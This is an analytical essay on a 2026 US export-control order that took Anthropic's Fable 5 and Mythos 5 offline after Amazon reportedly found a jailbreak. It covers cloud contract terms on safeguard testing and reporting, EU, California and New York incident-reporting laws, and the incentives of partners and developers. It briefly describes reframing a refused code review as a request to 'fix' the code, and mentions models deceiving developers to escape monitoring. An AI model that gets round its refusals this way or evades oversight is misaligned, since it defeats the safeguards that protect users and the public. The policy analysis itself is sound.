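BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. It can privately send one company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was far broader, since it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

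Under the rule on "deemed exports", sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it to the country they come from, even if nobody involved leaves the United States. A California firm that shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in its own office may therefore need an export licence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied this reasoning to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The regulations do not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so those people could legally have kept using the models. But to serve only them, Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship and, for many, their immigration status. Anthropic and AWS generally do not know this, though a bank may know it about its analysts. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

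With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic and its hosts might have kept serving companies that could vouch for their staff. Lutnick's partial exemption of June 26 worked similarly, allowing approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies benefited, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

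The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned that export controls on a model could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it. The June 26 exemption let these employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5, the model Anthropic was trying to repair.

### The legal objections

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a section of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual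 support to that concern.

Lawyers' main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

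Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same point to Fable 5. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

The government could respond that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of the original model's answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. But the regulations already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. Giving a foreign national a finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code, slowly and imperfectly.

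Rozenshtein also suggests a theory in which the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so working attack code might qualify. However, Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, so a Canadian lawyer could not use Fable 5 to summarise a contract. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

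Critics raised other objections too:

- The provision on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for foreign nationals from every country, including US allies.
- A company may not need a licence for software that is already in wide circulation, and Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. The argument is uncertain, since the public could use the model but never received a copy.
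- Some courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, raised this possible First Amendment problem with Herrera and Nolan.
- Commerce may have skipped required steps. On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether it had followed the law's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They did so in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026).

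Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not conducted a review and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one. That may be right under the export regulations, but the House members were asking about the separate statute on emerging technologies, which Lutnick had also invoked.

Rozenshtein thought the legal authority "plausible", but he wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later assessments were more sceptical. *Harvard Law Review* called the legal backing "novel and uncertain", and Bullock thought it "very shaky".

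Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Enterprise customers can stop using a model whenever they like, but they have little control over its withdrawal and may have to go to court to regain access. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the most urgent reason for the suit.

Mayer Brown suggests a more open method for future cases. BIS could work out which technical features make a model dangerous, then publish a control in its temporary category for new technologies. Every developer would then know what level of ability concerns the government.

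### The settlement

Commerce could impose the controls without other agencies' consent, but the Pentagon and the NSA, among others, had a say in lifting them. When the House members asked on June 18 who in the administration could decide to restore access, there was no clear public answer.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. He wrote that BIS had first evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models. Sobhan (2026) summarises the terms in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, based on a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report any malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

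Anthropic published a longer list of four commitments the same day:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside them.
- **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the appropriate officials and let them test the new safeguards. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
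- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with officials and other developers towards voluntary rules on security and testing for the whole industry.

The commitment on information matters most to a partner that finds a jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, so the partner can no longer assume that a private report to Anthropic will stay between the two companies. Anthropic gave no deadline and did not define "significant". It may intend to define the term with its draft severity scale, since it hopes governments will use the scale too. The commitments do not include telling cloud hosts, although a host may need to act on the same information.

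Anthropic also promised to begin temporary protective measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and to create a team that watches the main reporting channels around the clock. These promises address the complaint that it moved too slowly in June. But neither Anthropic's list nor the terms that Reuters described set out when the government may demand a withdrawal, or how much time a developer gets to fix a model first, so the two sides could have the same argument over the next serious report.

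### GPT-5.6: a limited release without an order

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without a formal order. On June 26 OpenAI announced that it had previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, reports that the developer called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. Altman wrote on X that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The wider release followed in July.

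OpenAI could in principle have refused, since the June 2 executive order made cooperation voluntary. But Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI made its announcement. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict the spread of models from companies that ignored the order's process, according to S&P Global. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks PYMNTS quotes from Politico. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for such releases and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

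## What do contracts and laws require of each party?

Suppose a cloud host's security team finds a narrow jailbreak in a model it rents out, and nobody has used it in an attack. None of the main AI and product security laws in the European Union, California or New York clearly requires the host or the developer to report it, and no federal AI law does either. These laws mostly require reports only after harm or an attack has occurred. Public contracts restrict who may test a model's safeguards but mostly leave reporting to the finder. A private contract between the host and the developer may therefore be the only binding rule that applies.

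### Whose terms apply on each cloud

A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock has a contract with Anthropic as well as one with AWS. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models, and customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms by using the models. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service, so which companies the bank has contracts with depends on the model it picks.

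Anthropic's terms also govern Claude on Google Cloud. Customers who want Fable or Mythos there must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* as well, which lets Google store their prompts and answers and review them for abuse. The addendum allows storage for up to 60 days, but Google Cloud's technical documentation lists 30. Presumably 60 days is the contractual limit and 30 days is Google's current practice.

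Customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry also accept Anthropic's terms, according to Microsoft. A developer may also have legal rights over customers when Microsoft is the seller. For example, Microsoft sells Grok through Azure under terms that let xAI enforce its own usage policy.

Handling abuse on Bedrock is mainly AWS's job, but the contract gives Anthropic more power than it seems to use. The Bedrock terms incorporate Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which let Anthropic keep and review all data from its most capable models. Bedrock customers have therefore agreed to let Anthropic review this data, although AWS currently does not share it.

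Customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from data retention on Bedrock until December 31, 2026, so their data may not be available to anyone. If one of their employees used a jailbreak during the exemption, AWS would have no stored traffic to search afterwards.

### Who may test the safeguards

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids intentionally bypassing Claude's guardrails, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It covers customers who use Claude through a cloud platform. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The policy permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but this exception is in the rules on breaking into computers, so it doesn't clearly extend to jailbreaking Claude.

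OpenAI has similar restrictions. A 2025 version of its business agreement barred customers from bypassing safety mitigations, and an October 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* prohibited "unsolicited safety testing". Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that the restrictions differed greatly in how strict and specific they were. They also identified particular complications for security researchers.

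Anthropic's rule depends on intent, which can be hard to establish. If Fable 5 refused to review some code, a programmer might ask it to fix the code instead, as Amazon's researchers did, simply to finish their work. The researchers were deliberately testing the model, so they would have needed authorisation under the standard policy. It is unclear whether they had it, though one of Amazon's private agreements with Anthropic may have provided it.

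AWS has two policies that treat security research differently. Its responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025) bans intentional circumvention of safety filters, including those of third-party models, and has no exception for research. In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, even when the researcher bypasses technical protections, and states that this policy prevails over conflicting terms.

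But AWS cannot give permission on another company's behalf, and it warns researchers that third parties are not bound by its promise. Someone who tests Claude on Bedrock could have AWS's protection and still breach Anthropic's terms. They could also face legal costs, because the Bedrock terms require a customer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from the customer's violations of the usage policy.

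Microsoft is more welcoming and, in its rules for security testing, encourages attempts to get past an AI model's restrictions. A 2025 version of its code of conduct for AI customers also lets them generate otherwise prohibited content for permitted tests. These rules cover services that Microsoft owns or manages, which would include its Copilot products. They probably don't cover Claude in Foundry, since Anthropic operates it.

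### Who must report a flaw, and who may share it

The closest thing to a reporting duty in Anthropic's Bedrock terms is a clause that requires a customer to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes that someone has compromised its account or is attacking the account in a way that may harm the service. The clause does not cover a jailbreak discovered in an ordinary test. In its usage policy, Anthropic asks people to report harmful answers by email or through a feedback button, and its commercial terms leave feedback to the customer's "sole discretion".

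Researchers who want AWS's legal protection must report a potential security problem to AWS, rather than to the model's developer, within 72 hours of identifying it. If the flaw affects another company's product, AWS promises to notify that company and to withhold the finder's name unless the finder agrees to share it. A bank's report of a Claude jailbreak should therefore reach Anthropic, if AWS accepts a jailbreak as a vulnerability. The policy does not address flaws that AWS's own staff find in a partner's product.

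Microsoft requires finders to report vulnerabilities in its services immediately, through its own portal.

Under the Bedrock terms, a customer's prompts and the model's answers are the customer's confidential information, so the bank can apparently show a jailbreak prompt and its result to another developer or a regulator without breaching the confidentiality clause. Anthropic, as the recipient, may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them.

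That restriction is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in June to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The terms allow disclosures that the law requires, but the promised notices are voluntary. Anthropic might rely instead on a clause that lets it use customers' feedback without obligation to them. It could also describe the technique without passing on the customer's text. A customer that cares whether officials see its report would do better to agree with Anthropic in writing on whether it can be shared before sending it.

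### Who may suspend service

Anthropic may suspend a Bedrock customer if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, the customer has broken the rules, or the law prohibits it from providing the model. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice, but it is not liable for the customer's losses. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* quotes an almost identical clause from Anthropic's main commercial terms, as captured in May 2026. The export control order of June 2026 was the kind of event these clauses cover, so a customer that lost access to Fable 5 was unlikely to be compensated by Anthropic.

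The hosts keep similar powers, as the public terms for Claude show:

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles abuse of Fable 5 | AWS | Google, with data sharing to Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who can authorise a jailbreak test | Anthropic; AWS protects good-faith researchers only from its own legal action | Anthropic | Anthropic, probably, since Microsoft's testing rules cover what it owns or manages |
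| Reporting duties | Customers report compromised or attacked accounts to Anthropic; researchers under AWS's policy report to AWS within 72 hours | Google's addendum has no duty to report a jailbreak | Finders report flaws in Microsoft's own services to Microsoft immediately |
| Who can suspend a customer | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic or Google | Anthropic or Microsoft |

### The private agreements

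Customer terms contain little information about what AWS owes Anthropic. The two companies' hosting and investment agreements, which are private, could settle the main questions about June 2026, including whether Amazon was allowed to test the safeguards, whether it had to tell Anthropic first, and whether it could brief an official before there was a fix.

The same is true of the contracts for Project Glasswing. Anthropic's public terms state only that customers will see any extra conditions for such programmes before they get access. Developers' contracts with hired testers are also generally private, and so is the Frontier Model Forum members' information-sharing agreement. A private contract can be stricter or more permissive than the public terms, so nobody can infer from Anthropic's usage policy that Amazon broke a promise.

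Amazon pays outsiders for finding flaws in Echo speakers, Kindles and other devices, and the public terms of that bounty programme show what it expects when it is the company receiving a report. The terms, dated November 2025, bar participants from telling any third party about a vulnerability without Amazon's consent. Participants also agree not to share details "publicly or privately" with anyone. The terms state no exception for government officials.

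These bounty terms suggest that Amazon understands why a product's maker would want control over who hears of a flaw. It is fair to ask why Anthropic should have expected less control when Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury secretary in June. But the terms do not show that Amazon broke any rule, because they bind people who join Amazon's programme, and Amazon had not joined a similar one at Anthropic. Anthropic's public programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks opened only after that conversation.

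The device programme also fits the Fable 5 finding poorly, because Amazon treats a model's generation of malicious code as out of scope unless it directly affects the application's security. AWS's disclosure policy is closer to the finding in subject, and its terms are milder. AWS mainly asks finders not to disclose a problem publicly until the company has dealt with it.

### What triggers a legal duty to report

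The main laws impose duties at different points, but none requires a report to the authorities just because somebody has found a jailbreak.

| Rule | When it applies | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
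| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Since September 11, 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | The product's manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning within 24 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | From December 11, 2027 | A manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component of its product | The manufacturer, to the component's maker | No fixed number of days |
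| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | A critical safety incident | The frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | The frontier developer, to a new state office | 72 hours |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Since June 2026 | None; participation is voluntary | Nobody is obliged to report | None |

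### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act covers hosted models because it counts offering a general-purpose model through an online interface as placing it on the market. Its incident rule applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's leading models almost certainly exceed that threshold.

The duty to report belongs to the provider, which is normally the company that develops the model and markets it under its own name, so Anthropic is the provider of Claude on Bedrock. A host does not become the provider just by offering someone else's model, but it could become one by modifying the model heavily. European Commission guidelines issued in July 2025 suggest a threshold for this, which is a modification that uses one third of the computing power of the original training. Amazon, Google and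 Microsoft are the providers of the models they develop themselves.

An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A jailbreak that researchers have demonstrated only in their own tests has led to none of these.

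The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

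Two other provisions of the code could matter before anyone is hurt. Signatories must tell the AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and must update that report if they have reason to think something has materially undermined the justification. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well undermine it, but one narrow jailbreak probably would not, particularly if the developer had already told the office that it expected some.

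The other provision protects independent evaluators who receive access from a signatory for monitoring a model after release. A signatory may not retaliate against them for testing a model and publishing what they find, as long as they follow its disclosure procedure and meet certain other conditions. That procedure normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, although a signatory can ask for longer if publication would materially increase the risk. A cloud host that sells the model is unlikely to qualify as an independent evaluator, so it could not count on this protection.

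Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) contains the legal rule closest to what a partner ought to do. From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too. Telling the supplier is a central convention of voluntary disclosure, and this rule would make it a legal obligation for downstream firms.

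EU law fits hosted AI models poorly. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, along with any remote processing they need to work, if the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design. A cloud host that rents out access to Claude is selling a service, and cloud services mostly fall under the NIS2 directive, which requires operators to report significant incidents. A jailbreak that succeeds in the host's own lab and doesn't affect its systems or customers hardly counts as a significant incident.

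Three variations show how much depends on the way a company supplies the model:

1. A bank builds an internal assistant on Claude. The bank doesn't sell the assistant, so it is not acting as a manufacturer under the CRA.
2. A software company sells an accounting program that includes a small AI model running on the customer's computer. The model is a component, and from December 2027 the company would have to tell the model's maker about a vulnerability in it.
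3. The same program sends questions to Claude on Bedrock instead. The accounting company did not design Claude and has no responsibility for its design, so Claude may fall outside the regulated product. The reporting duty would then be doubtful, although the company may have discovered exactly the same kind of jailbreak.

The CRA is more likely to cover a developer's own downloadable app than the third case, because the developer designed both the app and the model behind it. Even then, someone would have to decide whether a jailbreak is a "vulnerability", which the CRA defines as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt that makes an assistant leak a user's files fits that definition better than one that makes it explain a known software bug.

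The duty to tell the authorities is already in force, but it is narrower. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, so tests by friendly researchers on their own accounts don't count. Judging by the public record, EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would not have triggered this duty either, because its catalogue entry listed no known exploitation.

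The CRA allows anyone to voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, even if no attack has occurred.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic must report critical safety incidents involving Claude no matter whose cloud it runs on. AWS has no such duty for Claude because it did not train the model.

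The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and a developer's loss of control of its model, but each counts only if death or bodily injury follows. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

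A jailbreak could lead to the third kind, but the threshold is very high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model also acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a jailbroken model to write its attack software but directed the attack itself, the developer would apparently have nothing to report under this part of the law, regardless of how much the gang stole.

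SB 53 may be more useful for enforcing developers' own promises. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework said it would report every serious jailbreak to officials and its cloud hosts, the state could enforce that commitment. Anthropic made its June promises about jailbreaks in a blog post, which does not by itself make them part of its framework.

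New York's amended RAISE Act follows California's definitions closely but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident. The 72 hours start when a developer learns of an incident or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Reports will go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader reporting requirement than the final law. It covered unauthorised use of a frontier model and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak might have qualified without causing any damage. A developer would still have had good grounds for not reporting a narrow jailbreak, but it would have had to consider whether to report it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this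 broader requirement and brought the law closer to California's.

### The June 2 executive order

The White House issued *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) ten days before the federal government restricted Fable 5. The order covers software vulnerabilities and testing models before release, but it contains no procedure for a company that finds a jailbreak after release, which was Amazon's situation on June 11.

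The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the national cyber director, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real, and help prioritise and distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

A jailbreak report may describe both a software vulnerability and a weakness in the model, and the clearinghouse has an obvious role only with the software vulnerability. Suppose that a host's researchers bypass a model's safeguards and the model then finds an unknown vulnerability in a program that hospitals use. The clearinghouse could help the program's maker fix that vulnerability. Nothing in the order prevents the host from mentioning the bypass too, but the order does not direct the clearinghouse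 to assess jailbreaks, tell other developers about them or decide whether a model should stay online.

The White House ordered a separate voluntary framework for models. The NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

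The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not use it alone as grounds to sue for more time to fix a jailbreak.

Anthropic's later promise to report significant jailbreaks goes further than the order, and breaking that promise could bring back the export controls. But the promise doesn't bind Amazon or any other host, and it might not cover a narrow jailbreak.

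### Bills before Congress

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

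For the host with an unexploited jailbreak, the main change would be in what the government could do after hearing about it. Officials could use a law written for AI models instead of adapting export controls as they did in June. The SAFE AI Act might also change how officials hear about a jailbreak, since evaluators working inside the developer could learn of it without waiting for a formal report. But if the host kept its finding to itself, the developer and the government could both still be unaware of it.

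### If someone uses the jailbreak

The result changes if someone is harmed, though less than one might expect. Suppose the host tells nobody about its jailbreak. A month later a criminal finds the same technique, uses the model on Bedrock to help attack a hospital in Lyon, and a patient dies because doctors cannot open her records.

The EU's code of practice would give the developer ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved, or two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning probably would not apply to the model, because the criminal used a hosted service. California would not require a report of one death in an attack that a person directed, and neither would New York in January, under its amended definitions.

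All of these duties fall on the developer, but the developer may not know that its model played any part. AWS would hold any record of the criminal's requests. The hospital would know about the attack but probably not which model the criminal had used. The EU deadline runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and none of the AI-specific laws discussed here requires the host to tell the developer.

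## Can partners and developers be trusted to report against their own interests?

Neither the partner's word nor the developer's is enough by itself. A partner may have commercial reasons to exaggerate or withhold a finding, and a developer usually benefits if the finding seems minor. Amazon, Anthropic and the US government all had such interests in June 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show why any of them acted as it did.

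Two proposals would make such claims easier to check. The FLARE-AI reporting system can send one report to many organisations, and CNAS wants government specialists to test reported jailbreaks. Either would have improved the evidence in the Amazon case, but officials would still have had to decide whether Fable 5 should stay online.

### What a partner stands to gain or lose

Amazon invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and uses them. Anthropic also trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown on Anthropic's Fable model*. Amazon also sells competing models and sells cloud services to government agencies. Each role could give Amazon reasons both to report a flaw and to stay quiet.

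| Amazon's role | Possible reason to report a flaw | Possible reason to stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | An early repair protects Anthropic's value | Bad news could reduce the value of its stake |
| Supplier and cloud host | Criminals might misuse the model on Amazon's own cloud | A withdrawn model earns nothing, and customers lose a product |
| Customer | Attackers could use the flaw against Amazon's systems | Amazon's staff could lose the model |
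| Rival | A competitor's setback might help Amazon's models | Officials might restrict Amazon's models next |
| Government contractor | Officials may value a supplier that warns them | A false alarm would damage its credibility |

Amazon's investment alone was very large. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Five days before Fable 5's release, Fortune (2026) predicted that Amazon and Google would be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's stock market listing. Like Amazon, Google both hosts Claude and competes with it.

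Analysts disagreed about what Amazon wanted. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) sets out a charitable reading, in which Amazon was genuinely unnerved by what its researchers saw and wanted the government to know. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, was more suspicious, saying Amazon would "view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group, a research firm, said Amazon was losing the race to build the best models, so a setback for the leader did Amazon little harm.

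Linthicum and Hinchcliffe reasoned from Amazon's market position but offered no evidence of what its executives intended. Hinchcliffe's point is also hard to reconcile with the size of Amazon's stake. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about every leading developer's models, which fits a general concern better than a wish to hurt one company. But that account comes from people familiar with Amazon.

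Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. They thought he almost certainly knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration. One Amazon engineer told them colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

Much of the commentary asked why Amazon spoke up. Silence may be more common, and it is much harder to detect. If an investor's researchers find a serious jailbreak shortly before a share listing and their managers decide not to mention it, outsiders have nothing to investigate. Hired testers may stay silent because they depend on developers for future work, and a bank may do so because it has built its systems around a model and doesn't want to lose it. A partner's conflict of interest is therefore a good reason to check its report, but not to dismiss it.

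### Why a developer prefers a low rating

Anthropic had just as strong an interest in how Amazon's finding was judged. Its main product was offline, and it had confidentially filed to list its shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Anthropic could say the government had overreacted if the finding was minor, but a serious finding would mean it had released a dangerous product.

A low rating can also limit who hears about a finding. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about "significant" jailbreaks without defining the word, so in practice it can decide which findings the government learns about.

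Developers also have an interest in how powerful their models seem. The Decoder reports that some observers blamed the crackdown on Anthropic's marketing, which had stressed how dangerous Mythos's hacking abilities were. A developer would like customers to believe that its model is exceptionally capable, but also that bypassing its safeguards doesn't expose those exceptional capabilities. Both claims can be true if the safeguards work well, but an outsider can test the first much more easily than the second.

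Some incentives push developers towards honesty. Cloud hosts have their own researchers, who could expose a misleading account, and officials would then be less likely to believe the developer next time. Anthropic also named the models that it said could match Fable 5's results, so others with the test material could check the claim. Anthropic's draft severity scale prevents assessors from lowering a calculated score, which makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower rating at the last step.

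The government was not neutral in this dispute, having already quarreled with Anthropic. After the order, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the administration's actions, CyberScoop reported. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026). The administration denied that the earlier quarrel played any part.

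### The case for going straight to the government

The best argument for reporting a jailbreak to the government is that it can endanger people the developer can't protect. Anthropic, for example, can change Fable 5 but can't repair a hospital's computers. CNAS points out that when a jailbreak enables more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government can help likely targets strengthen their defences. If Amazon's technique had given the public Mythos 5's full abilities, even a few days' warning might have helped banks and power companies.

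A partner may also go to officials because the developer isn't responding. Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who reported a flaw in DALL-E 3, wrote to members of Congress more than seven weeks after sending a report to OpenAI, which he says did not reply. In the Anthropic case, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company refused to fix the problem, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it had been dismissive. But both were describing Anthropic's behaviour after Jassy had spoken to the Treasury secretary, so their complaints cannot justify his call, though they may help to justify the government's order.

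Amazon's public statement suggests another reason: responsibility to its customers. Amazon mentioned its many "private and public sector customers", and a host could reasonably feel obliged to warn a government agency that relies on its services. However, Amazon did not say in the statement that it had acted out of such a duty, and a private conversation with the Treasury secretary does nothing for most of its customers.

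### The case against

Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal remedy for a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the flaw. If every jailbreak went to senior officials first, they would receive a steady stream of reports about flaws that only the developer could fix.

A company could also use a report to the government to hurt a rival. It could truthfully report a small flaw in the rival's model but present it as alarming, so that officials take action that damages the rival. Linthicum and Hinchcliffe's remarks show why people would suspect this motive even when a report is honest. That suspicion is itself harmful, because officials may discount a real warning from a competitor.

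A finder who reports a vulnerability also loses control over the response. Amazon may have wanted only a better classifier, but within about a day of Jassy's conversation with the Treasury secretary, the government had issued an order that took two models offline worldwide. According to Luta Security, Katie Moussouris, the outside expert Anthropic consulted, considered that response "heavy-handed and hasty". Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the order, told Axios that it set a precedent against defensive security research with American models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

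Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI developers less open with the government, Nolan reports. Developers could also become less open with their partners. A developer that expects its cloud host to call the White House may give the host's researchers less access, and they would then find fewer flaws.

Most of these objections are to telling the government before telling the developer, or before the developer has had time to respond. They are weaker against telling both. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the White House, but neither Herrera and Nolan nor Roytburg mentions Amazon warning Anthropic that it was about to brief officials. Such a warning would have had little downside for Amazon, since nobody has publicly shown that attackers were using its technique, and its researchers had tested the model only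 on known or planted flaws. If they had seen an attack under way, or had used Fable 5 to find a new critical flaw in software that hospitals run, calling the government immediately would have been much easier to defend.

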